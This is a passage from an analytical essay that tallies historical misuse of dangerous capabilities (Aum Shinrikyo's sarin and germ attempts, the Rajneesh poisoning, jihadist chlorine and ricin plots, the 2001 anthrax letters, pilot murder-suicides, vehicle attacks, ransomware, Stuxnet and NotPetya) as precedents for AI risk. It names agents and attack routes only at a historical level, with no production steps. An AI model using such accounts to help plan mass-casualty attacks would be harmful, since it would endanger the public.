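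The leaders of the weapons projects also exaggerated their progress to win Asahara's favour, so he had little chance of finding out that the work was going badly. Aum was in a hurry and began producing material in bulk without evidence that it had a dangerous germ. The equipment for releasing the material worked poorly, and when it did work, members misjudged the wind.

The need for secrecy also hampered Aum's weapons programmes. The group avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that someone could trace its purchases, and it shelved the programmes several times when the police came near. Danzig's study described the police as "remarkably lax" but called the group's paranoia an important disruptive factor, because members expected raids far more often than the police planned them. Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States never had to halt their state germ programmes because of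 police investigations.

### Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto. Fox News reports that they wanted to kill the judges hearing a commercial dispute involving the sect. The wind shifted and the judges survived, but the gas killed eight people who lived nearby, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2008. The police wrongly suspected her husband, who had reported the attack.

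By March 1995 the police had finally connected Aum to other crimes and were preparing to raid it. Asahara learned of this on 18 March and ordered his followers to make sarin for an attack on Tokyo, probably to cause chaos and prevent the raid, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. On 20 March members released it in five subway trains during the morning rush hour. All five trains passed through Kasumigaseki, the station for the government ministries and the national police. The police raided Aum on 22 March and soon arrested hundreds of people.

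Published death tolls for the subway attack differ by one. The Japan Times (2020) reported that 13 victims had died by the end of 1996. The fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died in March 2020 at 56, after 25 years bedridden with severe brain damage. The Japanese Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injured, counting as injured only those who received compensation. The Jiji Press report *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* gives 14 deaths and more than 6,000 injured. Fourteen is the better figure because the gas caused the illness that killed Asakawa.

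Both attacks had practical aims. In Matsumoto, Aum wanted to kill some judges, and in Tokyo it wanted to stop a police raid. Its germ attacks came closer to Asahara's plan to hasten the apocalypse, but they are not known to have hurt anyone.

Aum's apocalyptic plan is harder to classify. Asahara expected to rule over whatever was left, and his followers expected to be the survivors. If imagined gains count, as they did in the case of the Nazi genocide, then Aum's war would have been for the group's advantage, though it would have killed nearly everyone else. Anyone reassured by the claim that the means of mass harm are rarely used for destruction alone should still count Aum as an exception, because such a group is just as dangerous however its motives are classified.

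### How close Aum came

Many researchers read the Aum Shinrikyo case as evidence that mass killing is hard. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if a group so rich and dedicated could not build an effective germ weapon, doing so must be difficult. *Assessing the Threat of WMD Terrorism*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, made a similar argument about chemical weapons and added that such groups are so rare that Aum is not a reliable guide to the future.

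Danzig's team drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Aum failed repeatedly but kept trying, and it eventually made a nerve agent that killed people. "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same," the team wrote. Danzig compared the pursuit of such weapons to Russian roulette, in which a group can pull the trigger many times before it reaches the loaded chamber. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, thinks bungling explains Aum's failures about as well as the difficulty of the task does, and that a later group may be less inept.

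The two readings fit different weapons. The pessimists' case is weak for germs, because fixing any one mistake would not have been enough for Aum to succeed. According to Bleek, even if Aum had obtained a deadly strain, its members would probably have struggled to grow it. If they had managed that, they would almost certainly have infected themselves, and their crude methods would have spread it to few other people.

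Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires four separate steps and that a group has a 30 per cent chance of completing each. It would complete all four less than 1 per cent of the time. Removing one obstacle completely would raise that to only about 3 per cent, but a group with a 90 per cent chance at every step would succeed about two times in three. Mistakes like Aum's therefore still protect the public well if a group can correct only one of them, but not if it can correct them all.

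The pessimists have a better case with sarin. By 1995 Aum had a working nerve agent, had already killed with it and was planning to make more. The batch for Tokyo was impure because members made it in a rush. With more time they might have killed many more people, though nobody can say how many. The rush was only partly luck, since a group that keeps murdering people can expect the police to come eventually. But the police came very late. Neighbours, parents, journalists and people who had fled the sect had complained about Aum for years, and the Los Angeles Times notes that much of the evidence had been available all along. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the survivors and bereaved families, told ABC News that the attack "could have been prevented".

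The attack alarmed officials outside Japan too. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. About a quarter of a century later, no such attack had happened. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, discusses whether the focus on Aum led the American government to pay too little attention to conventional attacks. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people without using any of the weapons in these forecasts.

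### RISE and the Rajneesh movement

A much smaller group had even more extreme aims. In 1972 a handful of young people in Chicago, who called themselves RISE, planned to kill off humanity with germs and repopulate the Earth themselves. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes RISE as a radical environmental group that wanted to replace humanity with a small number of enlightened revolutionaries. Two teenage students led it, and some of their recruits went to the police before the group had attacked anyone.

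The followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had a far more modest aim. From their commune in Oregon, they hoped to win a 1984 county election by making other voters too ill to vote. As a trial, they contaminated food in local restaurants with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) lists the poisoning and the Tokyo attack among the handful of chemical or biological attacks by terrorists that caused mass casualties.

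The Rajneesh poisoning, the largest germ attack in American history, harmed far more people than all of Aum's germ attacks, largely because making people ill for a few days is much easier than killing them. Health officials at first blamed the outbreak on careless food handling. They might never have learned it was deliberate if Rajneesh had not fallen out with his deputies and publicly accused them a year later.

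### Jihadist groups

Al-Qaeda's leaders were interested in weapons of mass destruction. Before the September 2001 attacks, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist whom Pakistan had dismissed for his militant views. Bin Laden said he had material for a nuclear weapon, and Mahmood drew him a sketch of a bomb. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that this claim was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent" and might use them if America used such weapons first.

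In May 2003, the Saudi cleric Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd issued a religious ruling that permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. He argued mainly that Muslims could retaliate in kind for the deaths he blamed on the United States. The fact that he had to argue for this suggests that some militants had religious doubts. But no large chemical or biological attack followed the ruling, so those doubts were probably not the main obstacle.

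Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq came closest to using a chemical weapon regularly. From late 2006 to the middle of 2007 it set off a series of truck and car bombs carrying chlorine. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that people were dying in the explosions but "nobody is dying from chlorine". American forces guarded chlorine supplies and killed or captured many of the bombers. Bergen notes that the war had by then helped to create an alliance it was meant to prevent, between the group and some of Saddam Hussein's former officials.

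This branch grew into the Islamic State, which seized much of Syria and Iraq in 2014. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. It used crude chlorine weapons dozens of times against Iraqi soldiers and Syrian Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas for bombs and rockets, but the gas was much weaker than what armies had used in the First World War. Those armies had chemical industries behind them, while the Islamic State was fighting on several fronts under constant air attack and soon lost the cities where it could have made stronger gas.

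Several jihadists in Europe took an interest in ricin, a poison found in castor beans. Kamel Bourgass, an al-Qaeda supporter living in Britain, tried to make it, but the police uncovered his plot in January 2003 and found no finished ricin. He killed a police officer with a kitchen knife during his arrest. In 2018 police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State who had been working on a ricin weapon. Neither man used ricin on anyone, nor did a doctor whom Indian police arrested in 2025. Bergen observes that terrorists' ricin weapons have almost always been duds.

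### Why they relied on guns and explosives

Jihadist groups had educated members. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 men responsible for five major attacks on Western targets. More than half had been to university, and all the masterminds had degrees. Engineering was the most common subject. Engineers are useful to a group that makes bombs, but their training does little to prepare them to grow pathogens.

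Conventional weapons are also quicker to make. Danzig's team gave a rule of thumb, quoted by Fox News, that conventional bombs take days to make, chemical weapons weeks, biological weapons months and nuclear weapons years. A group that the police or an air force is hunting may not have months. It also takes less risk with a familiar weapon, since it loses money, people and secrecy when a project fails. On New Year's Day 2025, an Islamic State supporter in New Orleans killed 14 people with a truck. Aum, which had built a factory for its weapon and employed a staff of chemists, killed the same number in the Tokyo subway.

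Jihadist groups may have been content with guns and explosives and experimented with gas only for its effect on morale, or they may have wanted something worse and been unable to make it. The Islamic State's behaviour supports the second explanation, at least for chemical weapons. It used chlorine and weak mustard gas repeatedly once it had them, so it would probably have used a stronger agent too. In terms of the risk formula, it made many attempts and caused little harm with each. Aum's germ programme also made many attempts, but none of them worked. Neither case is evidence that people who want such weapons will hold back once they have them.

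### Which groups seek such weapons

Most violent groups never try to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Asal and colleagues analysed data from 1998 to 2012 on 140 insurgent organisations to find out how the few that did differed from the rest. Earlier work had looked mostly at groups' structure and surroundings, and this study also examined their behaviour. Organisations that attacked cultural sites were more likely to seek CBRN weapons and to use them. The researchers see such attacks as a sign that a group is willing to break widely shared rules in order to shock. They conclude that CBRN weapons are part of a larger strategy of spreading fear, which would make their use a means to an end.

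Al-Qaeda in Iraq fits the finding well. In February 2006 it bombed the shrine at Samarra, one of the holiest sites in Shia Islam, and it began using chlorine later that year. But the statistical link does not show that a taste for breaking rules leads groups to these weapons. Attacks on religious sites are also typical of sectarian wars, which are unusually brutal in many other ways. And so few groups seek CBRN weapons that a handful of them could account for much of the result.

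The study covers insurgents, so its findings may not apply to sects like Aum or to people acting alone. It is still useful in practice because a group's attacks on shrines and museums are easier to see than its weapons research. Asal and colleagues also cite a database of 517 cases between 1990 and 2017 in which non-state actors pursued CBRN weapons. The weapon was used in 224 of them, so a list of attacks would omit more than half of the cases.

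### Supporters, members and reprisals

Brian Jenkins of RAND gave the classic explanation of why terrorists limit the killing. At a meeting in Los Alamos in 1975, he said that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). Many bombers at the time telephoned warnings to their victims, and suicide attacks were rare. In a report ten years later, Jenkins argued that mass killing with chemical or biological weapons would not serve most terrorist groups' purposes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). A group that wants concessions has to keep its supporters, and a massacre can drive them away and provoke a much harsher response from the government.

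Jenkins's remark described the 1970s well but did not hold as a general rule. Aum attacked commuters in 1995, McVeigh bombed Oklahoma City a month later, and al-Qaeda killed thousands in 2001. The 2001 attacks do support half of the remark, because al-Qaeda wanted an enormous audience and had decided that many deaths would help it get one. It was trying to drive the United States out of the Middle East and win recruits, so the violence was still a means to an end. Its leaders differed from those of 1970s groups in how much killing they thought their supporters would accept.

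The fears that followed in the United States also proved exaggerated. RAND's *U.S. More Able Than Ever to Combat Terrorism* (2016) reported that jihadists had killed fewer than 100 people in the country in the 15 years since the attacks, and that the authorities had stopped close to 90 per cent of jihadist plots. These figures reflect policing more than restraint, since the plotters were willing to kill.

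Fear of reprisal restrains some groups much more than others. A movement with land, offices and a political wing has a lot to lose. The Islamic State had land, but a US-led coalition was already bombing it, so using mustard gas could bring little extra punishment. Threats also do little to deter people who believe that the end has come anyway. Aum feared the police enough to dismantle its plants in 1990, but in 1995 the same fear led it to attack.

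Supporters had no influence on Aum's plans either. The sect did not need sympathy from outsiders, and it hid the plans from most of its own members. Only the dozen or so people in the inner circle could have refused, and their earlier crimes tied them to Asahara. The Fenians, by contrast, had argued openly about whether a bombing campaign was wicked.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think the need for agreement is one of the main protections against attempts to destroy humanity. A few people almost certainly would like to do it, for reasons that range from religion to personal despair. But such an attack would at present take several people, and in most cases all of them would have to want humanity destroyed. Few ideologies can persuade a whole group to accept the death of everyone, and the recruits who reported RISE show how easily such a plan can fail. Someone working alone needs nobody's agreement,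 but Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that an attack on that scale would be much harder for one person to carry out.

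## Biologists, pilots and drivers: people who already have the means

Some people could kill many others without recruiting anyone or learning anything new. Microbiologists work with dangerous germs, airline pilots fly planes full of passengers, and almost any adult can drive a car into a crowd. Lack of ability is usually not what stops them. To make the three groups comparable, the rates below count only deliberate attacks that killed at least five other people. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five, are the only known germ attack by an American biologist that meets this threshold.

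### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 were mailed in two batches, postmarked 18 September and 9 October. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), they went to NBC News, the New York Post and two senators, and probably also to a publisher in Florida. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and about 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. The five people who died were a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, none of whom was named on the recovered envelopes.

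The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to USAMRIID, an army research institute in Maryland. No other natural outbreak of that strain is on record, so the sender almost certainly got it from a laboratory. The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the institute. He was innocent and later received a large government settlement (Homeland Security Newswire, *25 Years After Amerithrax*). By 2007, genetic tests had led investigators to a flask of spores that Bruce Ivins, another researcher at the institute, had made and looked after.

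The other evidence against Ivins was circumstantial. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was not his habit, and he could not explain why. The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, about three hours from Ivins's home, outside an office of a sorority that Ivins admitted being obsessed with. He gave the FBI questionable samples from his flask, and after agents searched his house he threw away a book about secret codes. When an acquaintance suggested that he might be the mailer, he answered evasively and seemed worried that he might discover he had played some part in the attacks. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court heard the case.

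The scientific evidence is weaker than the FBI first made it sound. In the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), a committee concluded that the science could not settle where the spores came from. The FBI had looked for four mutations in samples from many laboratories. The National Academies recorded that eight of the 1,059 samples with tabulated results had all four. Seven came from Ivins's institute and the eighth from a laboratory that had received material from it. The pattern looks incriminating but is not conclusive, because the same mutations could have arisen independently elsewhere. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique to Ivins's flask, but nobody carried them out.

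*Anthrax* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also found that the FBI had not controlled its sampling rigorously or measured the uncertainty in its results. Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed* reports that one of the genetic tests had a false negative rate of 43 per cent, so the FBI may have missed other matching samples.

Neither the committee nor the auditors took a position on whether Ivins was guilty. Even a perfect match would have identified only a flask. The FBI would still have had to rule out everyone else with access to it, which it did by checking their alibis, skills and records. The case against Ivins is strong, but it was never tested in court. It is more certain that the anthrax came from an insider, or from someone an insider supplied, than that the insider was Ivins.

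Whoever sent the letters does not seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible. The first batch told readers to take penicillin and the second said the powder was anthrax, which gave victims a chance to get treatment. The Justice Department thinks Ivins wanted to save the anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for more than 20 years, and the programme did revive after the attacks. If so, the attacks were a means to an end, and no American biologist is known to have used germs to kill on this scale purely for destruction.

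### Counting the biologists

Transformer points out that biological attacks are extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctoral graduates in biology and biomedicine every year. The figure for 2024 was 9,700, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex*, but only 1,092 of those doctorates were in microbiology and immunology. Many of the others were in subjects such as ecology or neuroscience, which need not involve growing germs. The Transformer article's author, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, struggled to make sense of an entry in a protein database.

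A rate also needs the number of living biologists, not just the new graduates. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* gives 274,850 people with life-science doctorates in 2023, including 29,700 in microbiology and immunology. A narrower group is the 8,902 people whom the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, had approved for access at the end of 2024. If these numbers had been constant from 2001 to 2025, one attack in 25 years would give the following rates:

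- **All life-science doctorates:** 274,850 × 25 ≈ 6.9 million person-years, or about 0.15 attacks per million people per year.
- **Microbiology and immunology doctorates:** 29,700 × 25 ≈ 740,000 person-years, or about 1.3 per million.
- **People cleared for the most dangerous germs:** 8,902 × 25 ≈ 220,000 person-years, or about 4.5 per million.

These rates are rough. The period begins in the year of the attack, which raises them; they would be zero if it began in 2002. Because they are based on a single event, the standard statistical limits run from about 40 times lower to more than five times higher. The choice of group matters even more. The Department of Justice called Ivins one of "the very few" anthrax researchers in the country who could have made such pure spores. If that means a hundred people, the rate is 400 per million per year, more than 2,500 times the rate for all life scientists.

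Official screening probably explains little of the biologists' good record. The FBI checks the records of people who apply to handle the most dangerous germs, but it rarely finds a reason to refuse them. In 2024 it identified 18 people who had to be barred, seven of them because they were in the country illegally. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports 192 rejections out of 31,349 applications up to then.

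More thorough tests would not help much, because attackers are so rare. The National Research Council illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. A fairly accurate lie-detector test, set to catch eight of the spies, would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. If the test were set to flag only about 40 people, it would miss eight of the spies. Would-be mass killers are probably much rarer among biologists than spies are in this example.

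Less formal selection may matter more. Biologists train for years under supervisors, and colleagues may notice odd behaviour. But these safeguards are not reliable either. One of Ivins's therapists said in court papers that he had made homicidal threats since graduate school, and he still had a long career at an army laboratory.

### Airline pilots

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, waited for the captain to go to the toilet, locked the cockpit door and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and 149 other people. The psychological study *Self-Crash Murder–Suicide* notes that he had rehearsed part of the procedure on the outward flight that day, and that in 2008 he had been in hospital with suicidal thoughts.

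A Bloomberg count, published in Insurance Journal (2022), lists four airliner crashes since 2013 that pilots caused deliberately or may have, with 554 deaths. Two are well established. The other is the crash of a Mozambican airliner in Namibia in 2013, which killed 33 people after the captain locked out his co-pilot. The two disputed crashes killed more:

- **Malaysia Airlines flight 370** disappeared in 2014 with 239 people aboard. Investigators found that someone had probably flown it off course on purpose, but the official report does not identify who did it or why.
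- **China Eastern flight 5735** dived into the ground in 2022, killing 132. A person familiar with the inquiry said that data from the flight recorder suggested someone in the cockpit had started the dive. Chinese investigators had released few details when Bloomberg made its count.

The crash of Air India flight 171 in June 2025 may be a fifth case. India's preliminary report found that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to cut-off just after take-off, but did not say who moved them or why. If that crash was deliberate, pilot suicide has killed about 800 people since 2014, according to AirlineRatings' *800 Lives Lost*, which includes the other disputed cases.

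If there were about 300,000 airline pilots worldwide from 2013 to 2025, which is probably the right order of magnitude, those 13 years make 3.9 million pilot-years. The two established cases give a rate of about 0.5 per million pilots per year, and all five give 1.3. Insurance Journal also lists four crashes before 2013, which killed 389 people.

Very few suicidal pilots kill their passengers. Surveys suggest that between 4 and 8 per cent of airline pilots have contemplated suicide, about the same as other people. Among 300,000 pilots, that would be 12,000 to 24,000. A study of 7,244 fatal aviation accidents between 1993 and 2012, described in Smithsonian Magazine, found that pilots or other crew members had apparently caused 24 on purpose, mostly in small aircraft.

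It's hard to say whether the few pilots who kill their passengers want them dead. Lubitz flew into a mountain without trying to reach a city, so he was not trying to kill as many people as possible. He may have wanted to die and not cared about anyone else on board. His case comes close to purely destructive use because he gained nothing from the other deaths. The pilots' rate of mass killing is high partly because a pilot's suicide can kill everyone on board, whereas most people who kill themselves have no passengers.

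Deliberate crashes by pilots now stand out because flying has become safer. Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* reports that fatal airline crashes fell from 226 in the 1970s to 49 in the 2010s, while air travel grew ninefold. Better engineering and training prevented accidents but did not stop pilots who meant to crash. By 2022, deliberate crashes would have been the second-largest category of airline deaths if the official statistics had included them.

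### The hijackers and the locked door

The 19 al-Qaeda hijackers of 11 September 2001 used four airliners as weapons. Each team included one trained pilot, and three of those four had learned to fly at schools in Florida the year before. The pilots' rate should exclude these men because they became pilots in order to attack. A low rate among people who already have a skill is only partly reassuring, because determined attackers can learn it, in this case with some months of lessons.

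The plan also depended on surprise. Most earlier hijackers had wanted ransom, the release of prisoners or a flight to another country, so airlines had taught crews to cooperate. The surprise lasted about two hours. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the hijackers crashed it in a Pennsylvania field short of their target.

Airlines then fitted reinforced cockpit doors. Crew members outside could ask to enter with an emergency code, but the pilot inside could refuse, in case a hijacker had forced someone to give up the code. Lubitz used this feature to lock out his captain, who spent much of the ten-minute descent trying to break in. With an ordinary door the captain would probably have reached the controls in time, but this isn't certain. The captain of EgyptAir flight 990 got back into his cockpit in 1999 and could not save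 the plane.

French investigators advised against changing the doors, because a weaker lock might let hijackers in again. European regulators instead recommended that two people always be in the cockpit. The China Eastern plane reportedly had three, so if that crash was deliberate, having other people in the cockpit was not enough to prevent it. The lock also gives more power to whoever is inside, and both crashes since 2013 that have been established as deliberate involved a locked door. They killed 183 people in total, compared with nearly 3,000 on 11 September. The doors may well have prevented more deaths than they contributed to, but nobody can say how many hijackings they stopped, because passengers are now also much more likely to resist.

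### Drivers

A driver needs no special training to attack a crowd. On 14 July 2016, a man drove a heavy lorry through a crowd gathered for the Bastille Day fireworks in Nice, killing 86 people. In the United States, at least three vehicle attacks killed five or more people each between 2001 and 2025. An Islamic State supporter killed eight in Manhattan in 2017, according to CTC Sentinel. A man drove through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, in 2021 and killed six, and the New Orleans attacker killed 14 on New Year's Day 2025.

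The country had roughly 200 million licensed drivers over this period, which makes 5 billion driver-years. Three attacks give a rate of about 0.0006 per million drivers per year.

| Group | People | Years | Attacks | Attacks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US life-science doctorates | 274,850 | 25 | 1 | 0.15 |
| US microbiology and immunology doctorates | 29,700 | 25 | 1 | 1.3 |
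| Americans cleared for the most dangerous germs | 8,902 | 25 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Airline pilots worldwide | About 300,000 | 13 | 2 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| US drivers | About 200 million | 25 | 3 | 0.0006 |

The biologists' rate rests on one case, and each rate measures how often people choose a particular tool, not how often they want to kill. The rates therefore don't show that biologists are more dangerous than drivers. Americans who want to kill strangers can usually get a gun, so most of them never appear in the figures for cars. Biologists who want to kill can usually get a gun too. In 2010 Amy Bishop, a biology professor at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, killed three of her colleagues with a pistol. She had a doctorate in the life sciences and wanted to kill, but her attack isn't counted as a germ attack because she used a gun.

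The rate at which drivers attack people has also changed over time, and imitation is a likely reason. In 1973 Olga Hepnarová drove a lorry into people at a Prague tram stop and killed eight. She had written to newspapers that she was taking revenge on society, but no wave of attacks followed. An al-Qaeda magazine recommended the method in 2010 and the Islamic State's spokesman did so in 2014, but the Nice attack in 2016 was the first on its scale in Europe or North America. In the sixteen months after Nice, drivers killed people in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and Manhattan.

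The timing suggests that one notorious success did more to spread the idea than years of written encouragement. But Islamic State supporters were also attacking with knives, guns and bombs in those years, so part of the increase may reflect more attackers. Better evidence of imitation comes from people who had no connection to the Islamic State. An anti-Muslim extremist drove into worshippers near a London mosque in June 2017, a far-right extremist killed a protester in Charlottesville two months later, and a man who resented women attacked pedestrians in Toronto in 2018. The FBI also said the New Orleans attacker had looked up a vehicle attack on a Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, shortly before his own.

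If these attackers were copying one another, then such attacks were rarer before partly because few people had thought of using a car this way. A risk estimate based on the record before 2016 would have been too low, even though the number of cars and drivers had hardly changed. Even so, the attackers after Nice were a tiny fraction of hundreds of millions of drivers.

Some attackers acted out of a private grievance rather than for a wider cause. In November 2024 a driver killed 35 people outside a sports centre in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, and the police said he was unhappy with his divorce settlement. Like Hepnarová, and Kehoe at the Bath school, he attacked people who could do nothing about his grievance.

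A car can kill only the people in its path, and an airliner only those on board and where it hits. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from one person to another, which limited the harm from the 2001 letters, but a contagious disease might have no such limit. One attack every 25 years that kills five people averages one death every five years. If that attack had started an epidemic and killed a million people, the average would be 40,000 a year, about as many as die on American roads, even though the rate of misuse among biologists would be the same. The average would rise further if many more people gained a microbiologist's abilities.

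## Malicious software

Malicious software, or malware, damages, spies on or takes over computers without their owners' consent. Many of these tools are dual-use, since security companies also use them to test their clients' defences. Software is the closest precedent to AI because thousands of people can copy and use a program that they could not have written, whereas they cannot copy a microbiologist's training.

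Some early malware came close to purely destructive use. In 1998 Chen Ing-hau, a student in Taiwan, wrote a virus that damaged hundreds of thousands of computers the following year. He demanded nothing, and later said he had wanted to embarrass antivirus companies for exaggerating what their products could do. Other virus writers were showing off or curious. They could write viruses at home with little risk, and their behaviour is some evidence for Bostrom's view that a few people will cause damage just to see what happens. But erasing a stranger's files is a much smaller step than killing the stranger, and people with these skills later found they could make money with them.

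### Extortion

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The first known case was in 1989, when the biologist Joseph Popp mailed about 20,000 infected floppy disks and told victims to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. Ransomware grew quickly as a business in the 2010s, once cryptocurrency let victims pay anonymous criminals in other countries. Gangs began renting out their programs to other criminals for a share of the ransom, so attackers no longer needed to know how to write ransomware.

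Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and just over $800 million in 2024, when police had disrupted some of the largest gangs and more victims refused to pay. These totals exclude lost business, which often costs far more than the ransom. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that British officials blamed a rise in the most serious attacks partly on ransomware.

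In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide locked some of the business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers emptied petrol stations in several states. The company also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. DarkSide then said in a statement, "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society," and promised to check its customers' targets in future.

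Criminals have reason to say such things even when they are untrue, but the statement fits their interests. The attack had led the American government to pursue them, and investigators soon recovered about half of the ransom. A gang that wants to keep collecting ransoms has reason to avoid a catastrophe, but it may still kill people through carelessness. In 2024 a ransomware attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals caused long delays, and one of the hospital trusts later found that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death.

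### Spying and sabotage by governments

Governments have used malware mainly for espionage, which works best when the victim's computers keep running normally. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks states such as China and Russia are highly likely to remain the greatest threat, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Espionage is the hardest use to count because spies try to go unnoticed, unlike ransomware gangs, which have to announce themselves.

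Sabotage is rarer. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. The United States and Israel almost certainly built it to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers, but it did almost no damage outside its target because its developers designed it to act only on one particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

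In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* blames both blackouts on Russian military intelligence officers and says they acted for Russia's strategic benefit. The charges have not been tested at trial. An American official called the blackouts the first known destructive attacks on civilian critical infrastructure, according to SecureWorld (2020).

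### NotPetya

According to the American charges, the same Russian unit released a far more damaging program called NotPetya on 27 June 2017. The hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program used all over Ukraine, and spread the malware through one of its updates. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but Defense Daily's *White House Blames Russian Military For NotPetya Global Cyber Attack* notes that its real purpose was to wipe computers. Victims who paid could not get their data back.

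The accounting software made Ukraine the main target, but the Ukrainian offices of foreign companies also used it and shared networks with the rest of their companies. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread automatically. According to SmarterMSP, it could reach even computers with the latest security updates because it also collected passwords from machines it had already infected. Its makers did not restrict it to Ukrainian computers and could not recall it after its release.

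WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) describes the collapse of the Danish shipping company Maersk's computer network, almost all of which the company had to rebuild. NotPetya also hit a drug company, a FedEx subsidiary and Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. A Pennsylvania healthcare provider with two hospitals lost its computer systems for heart care, radiology and surgery for about a week. As far as is known, nobody died as a result.

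CyberScoop puts the worldwide cost at up to $10 billion. This is a rough estimate from a White House assessment, but the scale is plausible because the American indictment lists losses of nearly $1 billion at just three victims.

NotPetya was the most destructive cyberattack to date when it struck, but it was not purely destructive use as defined here. The White House called it part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine, according to Fortune (2018). John Demers, the American official who announced charges against the hackers, thought they had also been satisfying "fits of spite". It is unclear whether they wanted to hurt companies outside Ukraine. They may have meant to punish firms for doing business in the country, or they may not have cared about the damage elsewhere.

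Stuxnet also spread well beyond its target, but the important difference is that its developers took great trouble to limit the damage it did where it spread, and NotPetya's did not. A weapon aimed at one country can therefore do indiscriminate damage that nobody wanted if it copies itself and its makers are careless. Germ weapons carry the same risk, as the Japanese army discovered when its own troops fell ill in Zhejiang.

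### Cyber war and cyberterrorism

In 2012 the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that cyber war would not take place. He held that an act of war must be political, potentially lethal and a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all much older than computers. According to Muravska's review of his 2013 book on the subject, Rid also argued that talk of war distracts from the real challenge, which is non-violent confrontation that may rival or even replace violence.

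Stone (2012), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, replied that war requires force but need not be lethal. His example was two American air raids in 1943 on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in Germany. The raids were meant to destroy machinery, and the deaths on the ground were incidental, but nobody would deny that the raids were acts of war. Stone also rejected Rid's view that an act of war must eventually be attributed to someone, since a government could use force secretly to pursue a hidden aim. Technology can turn a small physical act, such as pressing a few keys, into great violence.

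Stone is probably right about the word "war". His example also shows why Rid's point about lethality matters, because the two raids killed 479 people on the ground and no known cyberattack has killed nearly as many. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is better evidence for Rid. Russian hackers attacked government computers and a satellite network, but Russia relied mainly on missiles and drones to destroy power stations. Those strikes caused far longer blackouts than the hackers had in 2015 and 2016.

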